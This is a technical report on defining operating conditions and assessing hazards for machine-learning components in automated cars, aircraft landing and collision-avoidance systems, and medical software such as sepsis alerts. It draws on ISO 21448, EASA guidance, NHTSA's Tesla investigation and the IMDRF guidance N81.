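| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Finding an unknown unsafe scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2. The scenario moves to Area 1 once the team has fixed the system, or forbidden its use in that scenario, and shown that the remedy works. Nobody searches for Area 4 scenarios. The experts agreed that developers are unlikely ever to find every scenario in Area 3, and those that remain are part of the product's residual risk. They also said that their methods help each other, since road testing finds new scenarios by luck and engineers can then generate variations of them in simulation.

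Analysts can search for triggering conditions in two ways. They can start with a sensor or algorithm and ask what would make it fail. A camera needs contrast, for example, so a white lorry against a bright sky is a candidate. Analysts can also start with a condition on the road and ask how each part of the system would respond. Road works bring cones, odd lane markings and people crouching beside machines, any of which could be new to the detector.

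A search that starts from the system can only find conditions that trigger limitations the engineers already know about. This is a problem for a learned component, because its developers often don't know what it has learned to rely on. A search that starts from scenarios doesn't need that knowledge, but it produces far more combinations than anyone can examine.

### A worked example: the highway chauffeur

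Becker and colleagues carried out both searches in a study for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They analyzed a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur", which uses cameras, radar, satellite positioning and maps to keep to its lane and change lanes on divided highways at up to about 80 mph. The study was purely analytical, with no simulation or road tests. It used the 2019 predecessor to ISO 21448, a PAS that covered only Levels 1 and 2, so the researchers had to extend the method to Level 3.

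For the scenarios, they compiled 210 variables from an existing ODD taxonomy, the PAS and the coding manuals of the US database of fatal crashes. They grouped the variables by how long each condition lasts and how normal it is.

| Type of condition | Variables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent across a region | 31 | Road class, lane type |
| Permanent at one place | 45 | Curves, hills, bridges |
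| Temporary, part of normal driving | 84 | A rain shower |
| Temporary, unexpected | 50 | A stalled car, a pedestrian darting into the road |

The crash database was especially useful for identifying bad behaviour by other road users, such as aggressive driving or walking at night without a light. However, it is biased towards conditions in which human drivers have crashed. A condition that affects only cameras, such as a shadow that resembles a lane line, may hardly appear in it.

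The researchers identified four hazards at vehicle level:

- The car leaves its lane or the road.
- It changes lanes into an occupied or obstructed space.
- It fails to complete a lane change and ends up between lanes.
- It interferes with a more important safety system, such as emergency braking.

They combined these with operational situations that excluded weather and the behaviour of other vehicles. An ISO 26262 team may treat a wet road as part of the setting in which a fault occurs, but in the ISO 21448 analysis it may be the cause, so the researchers left it for the search that followed.

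Simply listing road types revealed a hazard. Some highways have reversible lanes, whose direction changes with the time of day, and a car that drifts out of one could hit oncoming traffic head-on. The researchers couldn't identify reversible lanes in the crash data, so they had to judge the severity themselves. One remedy they proposed was to prevent the system from operating in such lanes without an adequate barrier. But a driver may not know which barriers are adequate, so the car itself would have to determine whether it was in a permitted lane.

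The study lists 59 triggering events that arise from the limitations of sensors, algorithms and the system as a whole. The table shows seven of them.

| Part of the system | Triggering event | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Lane markings have low contrast with the pavement | Leaving the lane; incomplete lane change |
| Camera | Black ice gives few visual cues | Leaving the lane; incomplete lane change |
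| Camera | Several objects move close together at similar speeds | Moving into an occupied space |
| Lane model | Skid marks or old markings resemble lane lines | All three lane hazards |
| Lane model | An off-ramp looks like a continuation of the lane | Leaving the lane |
| Object tracker | The car follows a swerving vehicle because markings are missing | Leaving the lane |
| Object tracker | The system tracks a lorry's cab but not its flatbed trailer | Moving into an occupied space; incomplete lane change |

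Following the vehicle ahead is a sensible backup when lane markings disappear, but it can fail if that vehicle swerves. Examining the camera or the algorithm would not reveal this problem. The researchers found it by analyzing scenarios, using a list of crash variables that includes erratic driving, and suggested checking the lead vehicle's path against landmarks. They identified crosswinds from the same list. A camera cannot detect wind, but the car can compare its planned path with the one it took.

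The algorithm entries are weaker than the camera ones. Many describe only an error, such as "the vehicle position algorithm incorrectly determines the host vehicle position in the lane". This entry describes the insufficiency but not what triggers it, so it would not count as a triggering condition under the current ISO 21448. An engineer using it in a real analysis would have no condition to photograph or test. Several rows also cite a hazard H6, although the final list stops at H4. The label is probably left over from an earlier stage, when the researchers considered two more hazards.

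How detailed an entry should be is a harder question, and the PAS was inconsistent about it. One of its examples was as broad as "special road conditions" that cause false radar echoes, while another was as narrow as heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors. Becker and colleagues kept most entries general and refined one to show how it could work. They began with lane markings that have low contrast or are too small or poor in quality, and derived four specific cases:

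- raised dots or reflective studs used in place of painted lines
- other non-traditional markings
- markings just after the surface changes from asphalt to concrete
- short markings in a construction area

The list ends with an ellipsis, appropriately, since the possibilities are nearly infinite. For a learned component, a triggering condition needs to be specific enough to guide data collection. A data team can collect pictures of reflective studs, but "low contrast" could mean almost anything, and the team would probably pick the first examples that came to mind.

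The other 22 triggering events concern the driver and the controls. In some, the driver doesn't understand something, such as a warning. In others, the driver makes a poor choice or a slip. Twelve come from the interface itself. In one, a passenger switches the central screen to a film and the driver loses access to the system's controls. In another, the system hands back control at the end of the transition period whether or not the driver is paying attention. According to the sources the researchers cite, a driver needs 10 to 15 seconds to take over, and a car at 80 mph covers more than 350 metres in 10 seconds.

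The researchers then proposed 126 remedies. Some improve a sensor or an algorithm, some improve warnings, and some narrow the ODD. A narrower ODD changes the specification, so the team has to repeat the analysis. The team also has to repeat it after choosing a particular camera, because the real part has limitations that the generic one did not.

A safety measure under ISO 26262 can also create work under ISO 21448. Becker and colleagues give the example of a limit on steering force, which engineers may add so that the driver can overpower a faulty system. The limit may also leave a fault-free system too weak for tight bends, so either the driving ODD has to exclude those bends or the car has to handle them another way.

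### A component rated QM can still cause a hazard

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that engineers should not treat a QM rating as proof that an AI component is irrelevant to safety, as they sometimes do with components. Their example is a Level 2 feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on divided highways with clear lane markings. An AI perception component checks whether the road meets these conditions. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs manual steering.

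Under ISO 26262, the team rated unintended activation of the feature as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, it rated the hazard S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, in agreement with the first analysis. Because both classes are above zero, the hazard needed further work. The researchers identified a hidden problem in what the model had learned as a possible cause, and proposed using different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is inside its ODD.

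The QM rating depends partly on the driver being responsible, but also on an assumption that the situation is uncommon. With S2 and C2, the ASIL table gives QM only at exposure E1 or E2. The same event would rate ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4. The first decision under ISO 21448 doesn't use the assumption about exposure, so the hazard reappears there. Events that are both S1 and C1 are an even clearer case, because they rate QM at every exposure level but still need analysis under ISO 21448.

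The example illustrates a gap in reasoning but doesn't show how often such components fail. Abbaspour and colleagues report no crash or measured error rate, and they assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level. Their main point holds without those numbers, because QM is a conclusion about malfunctions and a learned component can approve the wrong road without malfunctioning.

### Reduced visibility and Tesla's driver assistance

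Listing a triggering condition isn't enough if the countermeasure doesn't work. NHTSA is investigating whether such a countermeasure failed in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver assistance system that steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covered about 2.4 million vehicles and described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". On 18 March 2026, the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, according to the opening record, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* put the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million.

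By then, NHTSA had reports of nine incidents that might be related, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and was examining six more crashes. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and, as part of that change, introduced a system to detect degraded visibility. It also reports that in several of the crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis indicated that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it.

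Sun glare and fog are known conditions that almost any engineer would quickly think of, and Becker and colleagues listed reduced visibility and light reflections among camera limitations in 2020. In ISO 21448's terms, these crashes probably belong in Area 2, where developers know the scenario and have to show that their remedy works. NHTSA (2026) is therefore assessing the remedy, specifically whether the detection system identifies the degradation and alerts the driver early enough to respond.

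A countermeasure like this needs its own search for triggering conditions. If a car has only cameras, a check on picture quality must rely largely on the pictures themselves, and the software may misclassify some kinds of haze as ordinary empty road. The warning must also arrive while the driver still has time to act, so a correct alert may be useless if it sounds when the fog is already dense. Removing a sensor is another reason to repeat the analysis, because fewer conditions cause a camera and a radar to fail together than cause a camera alone to fail. This does not establish that the change of sensors caused the crashes.

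NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, still refers to a "potential failure" to detect the problem and alert the driver in time. This is more cautious than Electrek's report, which said the agency had found that the detection system fails to warn drivers. The investigation was therefore still open on that date. An engineering analysis often precedes a recall, but it is not a finding that a defect exists.

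PAS 1883 is voluntary and written mainly for higher levels of automation, but in it Khastgir recommends that drivers should not be able to activate a Level 1 or Level 2 feature when its ODD conditions are not met. A manufacturer that relies on the driver to judge the fog provides weaker protection.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules, adopted a regulation for automated driving systems that would make part of this work a condition of approval. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the central requirement is a safety case, backed by a safety management system, to demonstrate that the automated system poses no unreasonable risk. This resembles the approach of UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products.

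In a safety case, a manufacturer can argue only that a system is safe under stated conditions, so it has to define those conditions, the driving ODD, before making the case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the accompanying draft guidance explains in detail how to define the ODD and structure the safety case. It also covers how the system should perform in normal, critical and failure situations, and how manufacturers should report critical events once the cars are on the road.

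The regulation is not yet in force. The UN sent the draft, numbered 185, to the countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). They have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Otherwise it takes effect on adoption, around 30 January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object, or in those that agree to it but tell the UN they will not apply it from that date.

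## Stating the operational domain of an aircraft system

Aviation rules required manufacturers to consider operating conditions long before anyone proposed using neural networks in cockpits. In Europe, CS 25.1309, the certification specification for systems on large aeroplanes, requires systems to "perform as intended under the aeroplane operating and environmental conditions". It covers equipment required by the rules and any other equipment whose improper functioning would reduce safety. The US equivalent used a broader phrase, "under any foreseeable operating condition", until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aligned its text with the European one in 2024.

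Under EASA's guidance on CS 25.1309, the manufacturer defines a system's operating conditions starting with the normal operating envelope in the aircraft's flight manual, which includes limits on speed, altitude and weight. It adds any changes to that envelope during emergency procedures, and the turbulence, lightning, radio interference and precipitation that the aircraft may reasonably encounter. It also includes conditions inside the aircraft, such as vibration and variations in electrical power.

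### Testing equipment and assessing hazards

Manufacturers test individual pieces of equipment against RTCA's DO-160, a set of environmental test procedures. A laboratory may freeze a camera, heat it, shake it, spray it with water and expose it to simulated lightning currents. The severity of each test depends on where the equipment will be installed, so a camera on the nose is tested at harsher temperatures than a box in a heated cabin. A camera that passes the cold test still delivers a picture in the cold, but DO-160 has no test for whether a neural network can find a snow-covered runway in that picture.

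The functional hazard assessment examines a system's functions rather than its equipment. ARP4754B makes it part of system development, and ARP4761A describes how to do it. Engineers list what the system does and then how each function could fail. A function may stop, work only partly or give a wrong output, and the crew may or may not receive a warning. For each failure condition, the engineers work out the effects on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers in every phase of flight where the function matters. Wrong runway guidance, for example, is a nuisance in cruise but may be fatal just before touchdown. The engineers also consider conditions such as bad weather or an engine that has already stopped, where these would make the effects worse.

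Operating conditions therefore appear in several places, including the flight manual, the equipment tests and the hazard assessment. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adds the operational requirements, in which engineers traditionally record the conditions for a product's missions. EASA accepts this as established practice but considers it less formal than an AI-based system needs. A requirement such as "support daytime approaches to hard-surface runways" may be clear enough for a programmer, who can ask about doubtful cases, but a team collecting training images has to decide in advance whether to include faded paint, wet concrete and patches of snow.

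### EASA's concept of operations

EASA places the definition of the operational domain (OD) in a concept of operations (ConOps), which describes how people will use the system. The 2024 concept paper sets six objectives for this early work. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a runway-locating system that only advises the pilot.

| Objective | What the applicant does | Runway-locating example |
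|---|---|---|
| CO-01 | Lists the users, with their roles, responsibilities and assumed training | One pilot, qualified for visual flight and trained on the display |
| CO-02 | States each user's goals and high-level tasks | Line up with the chosen runway and descend to it |
| CO-03 | Decides what belongs to the system | Camera, processing unit and display, but not the autopilot |
| CO-04 | Writes the ConOps, including the OD and the division of tasks | The system shows deviations from the correct path; the pilot flies and decides whether to land |
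| CO-05 | Documents how users' input affects development | Pilots try out the display and criticise the alerts |
| CO-06 | Breaks the functions down and assigns them to parts | The network finds the runway; conventional software calculates the aircraft's position |

NPA 2025-07 now turns this guidance into proposed specifications. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain among the NPA's main subjects. Applicants who use the 2024 objective numbers will probably need to map them to the final specifications.

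The system boundary in CO-03 affects how many conditions the team has to list. For airborne equipment, a system is a set of related items that perform a function. In air traffic management, the European definition also includes people and procedures. The OD of a controller's tool would therefore need to cover staffing and working methods that an aircraft supplier might leave to the operator.

CO-04 calls for operational scenarios, each a sequence of actions that people and the system take in a given environment to complete a task. The sequence starts with what EASA calls a "triggering event", which may be as harmless as the pilot selecting a runway and is unrelated to a triggering condition in ISO 21448. The scenarios must also include degraded modes, in which the system doesn't perform as expected.

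The OD describes the environment of those scenarios through operating parameters, such as distance and weather, and their ranges. EASA also expects the applicant to record when the range of one parameter depends on the value of another. Applicants later refine the OD into a component ODD for the learned part alone. In advice to Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, EASA also asks the applicant what the system should not be used for.

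Functional analysis under CO-06 can show that only a few of a system's functions use machine learning. EASA's visual landing use case, based on a system from the company Daedalean, divides the work into 22 lower-level functions. Neural networks perform two of them, finding the runway in an image and computing its geometry from a cropped version. Developers can use conventional methods for the other 20, which include capturing the image, tracking the runway, monitoring the sensors and displaying guidance.

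### An operational domain for the runway example

Daedalean's system is for light aircraft landing on hard-surface runways by day, in weather good enough for the pilot to fly by looking outside. Its only external sensor is a camera. EASA lists six main parameters for the operational domain (altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather) but gives no ranges for them.

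*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) gives ranges for the aircraft's position. LARD is a public dataset for training and testing runway detectors. The paper calls its conditions an ODD, although in EASA's terms the aircraft's position and the weather belong to the whole system. The first four rows of the sample below use the paper's geometry, and the rows on the sun and visibility are invented.

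| Parameter | Sample range |
|---|---|
| Distance before the runway threshold | 280 to 6,000 m |
| Lateral path angle | Up to 3° either side of the centreline |
| Vertical path angle | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Bank angle | Up to 30° beyond 4,500 m; up to 15° between 4,500 and 2,500 m; up to 10° closer in |
| Sun | At least 10° above the horizon |
| Visibility and weather | At least 5 km; no rain, snow or fog |
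| Runway | Hard surface, fully visible, with threshold markings |
| Neighbouring runways | Any number, provided the aircraft is inside the approach cone of only one |

The bank angle is a dependent parameter because its acceptable range changes with distance from the runway. An aircraft may still be turning towards the runway 5 km away, but a 30° bank at 500 m from it would be alarming. A single limit of 30° for all distances would admit that dangerous approach, while a limit of 10° would exclude ordinary turns further out.

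Height and distance depend on each other even more strongly, so the sample uses an angle instead of EASA's "altitude". Bougacha and colleagues measure the vertical angle from a point 305 m beyond the threshold. Their range of angles allows heights of about 198 to 574 m above the runway at 6,000 m from the threshold, and about 18 to 53 m at 280 m. Two separate ranges, 18 to 574 m for height and 280 to 6,000 m for distance, would include an aircraft 574 m up and 280 m from the threshold, which would have to descend at about 44°. Using the angle excludes this case without a list of exceptions.

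The visibility and distance rows also have to be checked together. The sample's minimum visibility of 5 km is consistent with European rules, which generally permit visual flight below 10,000 feet in those conditions. But the camera can't be expected to find a runway 6 km away in 5 km visibility. The team has to limit the distance according to the visibility, or require more than 6 km visibility throughout.

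EASA's "time of day" needs similar care. At noon in late December, the sun over Stockholm is only about 7° above the horizon, so a daylight rule based on the clock would still allow landings into a very low sun. A minimum sun elevation would address this more directly. It would be better if the rule also accounted for the runway's direction, because a low sun behind the aircraft doesn't shine into a forward-looking camera.

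The last row follows *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which defines its domain at system level and requires the aircraft to be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. If two parallel runways are 400 m apart with level thresholds, and each cone extends 3° either side of the centreline, the cones overlap beyond about 3.8 km. An aircraft in the overlap at 5 km is outside the domain, even though a pilot would regard the approach as ordinary. The first version of LARD covered only single-runway airports. Bougacha and colleagues extended the domain in the second version because, they report, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic.

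Even a precise boundary may be uncertain in practice. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same runway appears in slightly different positions in different image sources. An aircraft near the edge of the cone can therefore be inside it in one source and outside it in another, so the researchers added an extended band with tolerances around the main domain. An aircraft system has a similar problem if its estimate of the aircraft's position is slightly wrong.

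As an example of a degraded mode, suppose glare hides the runway markings as the aircraft turns onto the approach, 1,500 m from the threshold. The system removes its guidance and sounds an alert. The pilot continues by eye if the runway is in sight, and otherwise abandons the landing. At 70 knots, the aircraft covers 36 m per second and reaches the threshold in about 42 seconds. The ConOps should therefore state how long the system may keep displaying its last position estimate before it removes the guidance.

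A second scenario should cover guidance that is wrong but looks normal, perhaps because the network has mistaken a taxiway for the runway. No alert sounds, so the pilot must have another way to notice the error. In daylight, looking outside may be enough. If the manufacturer later wants to add low cloud to the OD, the scenario needs a different safeguard, so the hazard assessment changes too.

### A method for writing the domain down

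EASA sets objectives for the operational domain (OD) but specifies no format or procedure. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried to fill this gap. In their method, a developer writes the concept of operations (ConOps), defines the OD, breaks down the functions, derives the component's operational design domain (ODD) and then considers the model's inputs and architecture. The ConOps, OD and functional breakdown describe the whole system.

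The developer builds the concept of operations (ConOps) by describing the current system, the reasons for changing it, the proposed system, the division of tasks and the operational scenarios. At least some scenarios must show what happens when the system operates outside its intended conditions. From the scenarios, the developer draws up a first list of attributes for the operational domain (OD) and sorts them into scenery, environment and dynamic elements, as in the standards for cars.

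Each attribute gets a row in a table, with a value, a unit and the word "include" or "exclude". The system may not be operated in an excluded condition. If an attribute is missing, readers assume that it has no effect, and the team has to check that assumption later. This rule is convenient but risky, because the table omits both the conditions that the team studied and found harmless and those that nobody thought of. A separate list of the conditions considered and rejected would let readers distinguish the two with little extra effort.

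After first drafting the operational domain (OD), developers compare it with the scenarios, search existing standards for missing conditions and ask subject experts. New attributes may require new scenarios and vice versa, so developers repeat the comparison until the OD and scenarios agree. They then verify that the OD covers the conditions in the system requirements.

Werner and colleagues applied the method to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system based on the ACAS X family, which advises pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. ACAS X relies on tables of precalculated advice that are difficult to fit on certified avionics hardware, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress the tables. To list the system's operating conditions, the researchers adapted a six-layer model of the road environment to en-route airspace.

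The resulting OD has 37 rows. Both aircraft must broadcast their positions by radio, with a range of at least 20 nautical miles. Traffic density must not exceed 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 75 aircraft within the minimum radio range. The aircraft carrying PYCASX must also be able to climb or descend at 2,000 feet per minute and turn at 3° per second. These performance requirements are easy to overlook because they concern the aircraft's own abilities, but advice to climb only helps if the aircraft can follow it.

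Some of the other rows are less convincing. The ConOps restricts PYCASX to European airspace, while the OD accepts every latitude and longitude. The OD excludes "adverse conditions" without defining them, so a pilot cannot tell when the exclusion begins. It also includes airspeeds from 0 to 600 knots and altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, which formally includes every combination of the two, even an airspeed of 0 knots at 66,000 feet.

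That last problem comes from the table format, which the researchers acknowledge cannot express conditions that link several parameters or change over time. It can show only the union of all permitted ranges. EASA expects the OD to include dependencies, so a developer needs to add them in another form. For the runway example, a few written rules beside the table would be enough. The researchers suggest a formal modelling language, which would also let software check the specification for contradictions but would make it harder for pilots and other non-specialists to read.

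Werner and colleagues report that their method completely fulfilled 72.2% of the requirements they considered and partly fulfilled the rest. In their published list, eight of eleven requirements are complete, which is 72.7%. The score is generous in one respect, because they count capturing operating conditions as complete despite the missing dependencies. They marked identifying users as only partly fulfilled and did not assess CO-05, which concerns users' input. They also judged their own method, and the score measures whether it produced the expected documents, not whether the OD is complete enough to keep aircraft apart.

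### From severity to assurance level

Once the ConOps exists, engineers can assess hazards in the conditions it describes. The table gives the usual probability target and starting assurance level for each degree of severity on large aeroplanes.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Starting DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in a billion | A |
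| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins; serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | Below 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margins; much higher crew workload | Below 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margins | Usually no detailed calculation | D |

Limiting the operational domain can lower the severity of an error. If the runway system is used only in clear daylight, a pilot who can see the runway may correct the approach in time when the guidance is wrong. The same error in low cloud could leave the pilot with only a few seconds to recover. By contrast, restricting a car feature to motorways reduces exposure to pedestrians.

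Restricting operation to clear daylight may still not be enough to meet EASA's requirements. EASA assumes that Daedalean's advisory system can contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous, and that linking it to an autopilot could make those conditions more severe. A hazardous failure condition normally requires DAL B, which is above EASA's initial limit for learned components. EASA also forbids applicants to reduce the assurance level of items inside such a component. An applicant would therefore have to show that the pilot or equipment outside the component keeps the effects of the component's errors no worse than major. In the US, FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) already applies Overarching Properties to a system above that limit, at the highest assurance level.

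### Why a failure probability is awkward

In conventional safety assessments, the failure probability calculation normally includes the hardware that runs the software and the reliability of the software's inputs, but not the software itself. A processor can break at random, while a program with a coding error will make the same mistake whenever the same circumstances arise. Developers use the assurance level to decide how hard to look for such errors.

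A trained network with fixed parameters is as repeatable as other software, since the same picture produces the same answer. But its developers expect it to make mistakes. A conventional team corrects the errors it finds, while a machine-learning team may release a network that it knows will misjudge one picture in 1,000. Leaving that error rate out of the calculation would treat it as zero.

EASA therefore wants test results to provide a cautious estimate of how often each type of failure will occur, with a margin for worse performance on new data. Applicants already have to allow for similar uncertainty in hardware failure rates, which are often imprecise. But EASA, like Luettig and colleagues, considers how to relate test results to failure probabilities an open research question. One difficulty is that the estimated error is an average over many inputs.

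A hypothetical runway network is wrong in one picture out of 1,000, and a filter passes on a wrong position only after ten wrong pictures in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten particular pictures all being wrong would be 1 in 10³⁰. If instead all the errors came from low sun, which affects one approach in 1,000 and lasts until landing, the network would be wrong throughout that approach and the filter would not help. The test score would be the same in both cases, but the failure rate in the second would be far above the limit for a hazardous failure.

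The engineers can't choose between these figures without knowing which operating conditions produce the errors and how long those conditions last. EASA's suggested procedure includes searching for conditions in which errors are concentrated, then changing the design or limiting its use. If low sun causes the errors, the applicant could exclude it from the OD, but would then have to revise the ConOps to explain how the pilot will know that the sun is too low.

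## Describing intended use, patients, users and settings for medical devices

Medical device standards have no equivalent of the driving ODD or the operational domain, and manufacturers instead record the same kind of information under several standards, including ISO 14971, IEC 62366-1 and IEC 82304-1, which covers health software sold without its own hardware. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators agree common guidance, published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81), which added a vocabulary for describing software.

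| Document | What the manufacturer writes down | Entry for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Intended use, foreseeable misuse, characteristics related to safety, hazards | Blood results may be hours old |
| IEC 62366-1 | A use specification, including user profiles and the use environment | Night nurses with eight patients each |
| IEC 82304-1 | Intended use, then requirements for the whole software product | Connection to the hospital's record system |
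| N81 | Fifteen features of the software and its context | Output arrives before a doctor has seen the patient |

No one is required to combine these entries into one list with ranges, so a condition can be missing from all four documents without any of them looking incomplete.

### From intended use to hazardous situations

Risk analysis under clause 5 of ISO 14971 begins with the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse can be deliberate or accidental, and it is reasonably foreseeable if the manufacturer could have predicted it from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a nurse might take the absence of a sepsis alert as evidence that a patient is well, or an emergency department might switch on an alert designed for wards.

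European device law also requires manufacturers to define a precise intended purpose and validate the device against it, according to *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning*, an overview by the consultancy Johner Institute. A manufacturer that specifies "adults in hospital" instead of "adults on general wards" has a bigger market but also needs evidence from intensive care and maternity units.

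The manufacturer next identifies the qualitative and quantitative characteristics that could affect the device's safety, and sets limits on them where appropriate. These limits are the closest equivalent in ISO 14971 to the ranges in a driving ODD. For the sepsis alert, one such characteristic is the age of the newest blood result, and the limit might be six hours.

Finally, the manufacturer identifies hazards and hazardous situations, in both normal and fault conditions. A hazardous situation exposes people to a hazard. Because the analysis includes normal conditions, a single standard covers what carmakers divide between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For example, the analysis includes a blood pressure reading that was correct six hours ago, even though it involves no fault.

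Software alone rarely causes direct physical injury, so in N81 IMDRF concentrates on hazards of information, such as wrong, late or missing output, and recommends considering indirect harm as well as direct injury. For example, a wrong sepsis score creates a hazardous situation only when staff rely on it or would have acted on a correct one.

### Users, surroundings and the computer platform

IEC 62366-1 requires a use specification. Its elements are largely the same as those of intended use in ISO 14971, but IEC 62366-1 covers users and where they work in more detail. A user profile includes occupational skills and working conditions. The use environment can include lighting, noise, temperature, hygiene rules and how often people use the device.

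The manufacturer uses the specification to identify possible use errors and write hazard-related use scenarios. Each scenario describes the tasks a particular user carries out in a particular environment, and how the device responds. One scenario for the sepsis alert could describe a nurse dismissing a message on a shared computer while looking for another patient's record. The manufacturer then tests selected scenarios with representative users.

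This approach is good at finding conditions that affect people but is less likely to find one that changes only the data. For example, if the laboratory buys a new analyser that reports slightly higher values, the use scenarios don't change, because the nurses' tasks, the screen and the ward stay the same. A further part of the standard, IEC 62366-3, will apply usability engineering to devices that use AI, but the Johner Institute lists it as under development.

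The ITU's *AI software life cycle specification* (2023), from the United Nations agency's focus group on AI for health, explains that IEC 62304 was written when most medical software was embedded in equipment. IEC 62304 leaves establishing user needs and validating the finished product to other standards, and IEC 82304-1 supplies those steps for software products. Under IEC 82304-1, the manufacturer documents the intended use, user and environment, makes a first risk assessment from them, and then writes requirements for use and for the system, which may include the hardware platform and connections to other software. A condition left out of the stated environment is likely to be left out of the first risk assessment too.

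### The features in N81

IMDRF lists seven elements of an intended-use statement: the medical purpose, the disease or condition, the patients, the users, the use environment, the contraindications (when the device should not be used) and the function of the software. The last element includes the software's inputs and outputs and how both fit into the clinical workflow. This is more than ISO 14971 requires, and inputs and workflow matter a great deal for a learned component.

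A longer description follows, with 15 features in four groups.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Medical problem | Purpose; disease or condition; patient population |
| Context of use | User; environment; timing within care; role of the output within care |
| Function | Type of output; source of input; autonomy; explainability; destination of output |
| Change | Who controls learning and updates; how widely a change applies; how updates reach users |

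IMDRF treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their contexts of use differ. One of its examples is software that displays trends from a heart-failure patient's wearable monitor. If only the patient sees the trends, they may miss a warning sign that a clinician could recognize. Adding a clinician as a user reduces that risk but introduces new hazards, because the same display must then make sense to two very different readers.

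An appendix links each feature to questions about risk. Some resemble a search for triggering conditions, such as whether noise, lighting or network connectivity could affect the device, or whether users could stop noticing frequent alerts. The questions are optional, and IMDRF does not intend them as a checklist.

The worked example in N81 is software that searches electronic health records for adults with prediabetes. It sends records above a risk threshold to a clinician for review and does not show the clinician the rest. IMDRF calls this conditionally autonomous, because the software alone determines which patients not to show. The same reasoning applies to a sepsis alert. A nurse who receives an alert can examine the patient and disagree with it, but has no output to review when the software does not issue one.

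Other parts of the example are less careful. The sample statement gives the purpose as diagnosing prediabetes but describes the output as the likelihood of developing diabetes, which is a different quantity and needs different evidence. The example also describes record data as regular inputs of "expected uniform quality" and concludes that they do not appear to introduce new risks. Uniform quality might be a reasonable assumption within one well-run clinic, but it is a poor one for a product that many hospitals will install.

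### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds

ISO/TS 24971-2, the June 2026 guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, covers conditions of use mostly in its annexes. In the final draft (ISO, 2026), risk analysis takes up little more than a page of the main text, and Annex C adds nine pages of questions. The 2023 predecessor from AAMI had about six pages on safety-related characteristics in its main text.

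The questions are meant to alert manufacturers to properties they might overlook. Jos van Vroonhoven, who led the working group, gave examples in an interview with Schmitt (2024), *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage*. Data from men only may produce wrong predictions for women, and data from a hospital for the elderly or from a single region may reflect a selection that the developers never noticed.

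As summarised in Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023), the predecessor also includes questions about intended use, covering whether the output informs a clinical decision or drives it and whether the same function is available without machine learning. The second question matters in practice on a ward, because staff who have stopped doing a manual sepsis check may have no alternative when the alert is unavailable.

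Reviewers disagree about how to use these catalogues. NSF warns against treating the document as a checklist and notes that its writers say the same about Annex C. The Johner Institute recommends the document "especially as a checklist", but finds its concepts inconsistent. A team can reconcile the two views by first listing conditions from its own knowledge of the ward, then using the questions to look for omissions. Starting with the questions is riskier because the team may stop once it has answered them all. Pat Baird, a member of the working group, told Schmitt that he still debates whether an incomplete list is better than no list.

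The table in Annex B lists hazards, harms and controls, along with the foreseeable sequence of events that leads from each hazard to a hazardous situation. NSF reports that its 15 rows include data storage, diagnostic information and overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data. A manufacturer can compare its own analysis with the table, but the table cannot include local facts, such as when a particular laboratory closes.

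Bias has its own annex. ISO's final draft defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others", where treatment includes observation and prediction. This is broader than the everyday meaning because it covers objects. A sepsis model that gives higher scores to samples from one brand of analyser is biased under this definition, even if it treats every group of patients equally. The team can therefore look for bias across equipment and hospitals as well as across age, sex and ethnicity.

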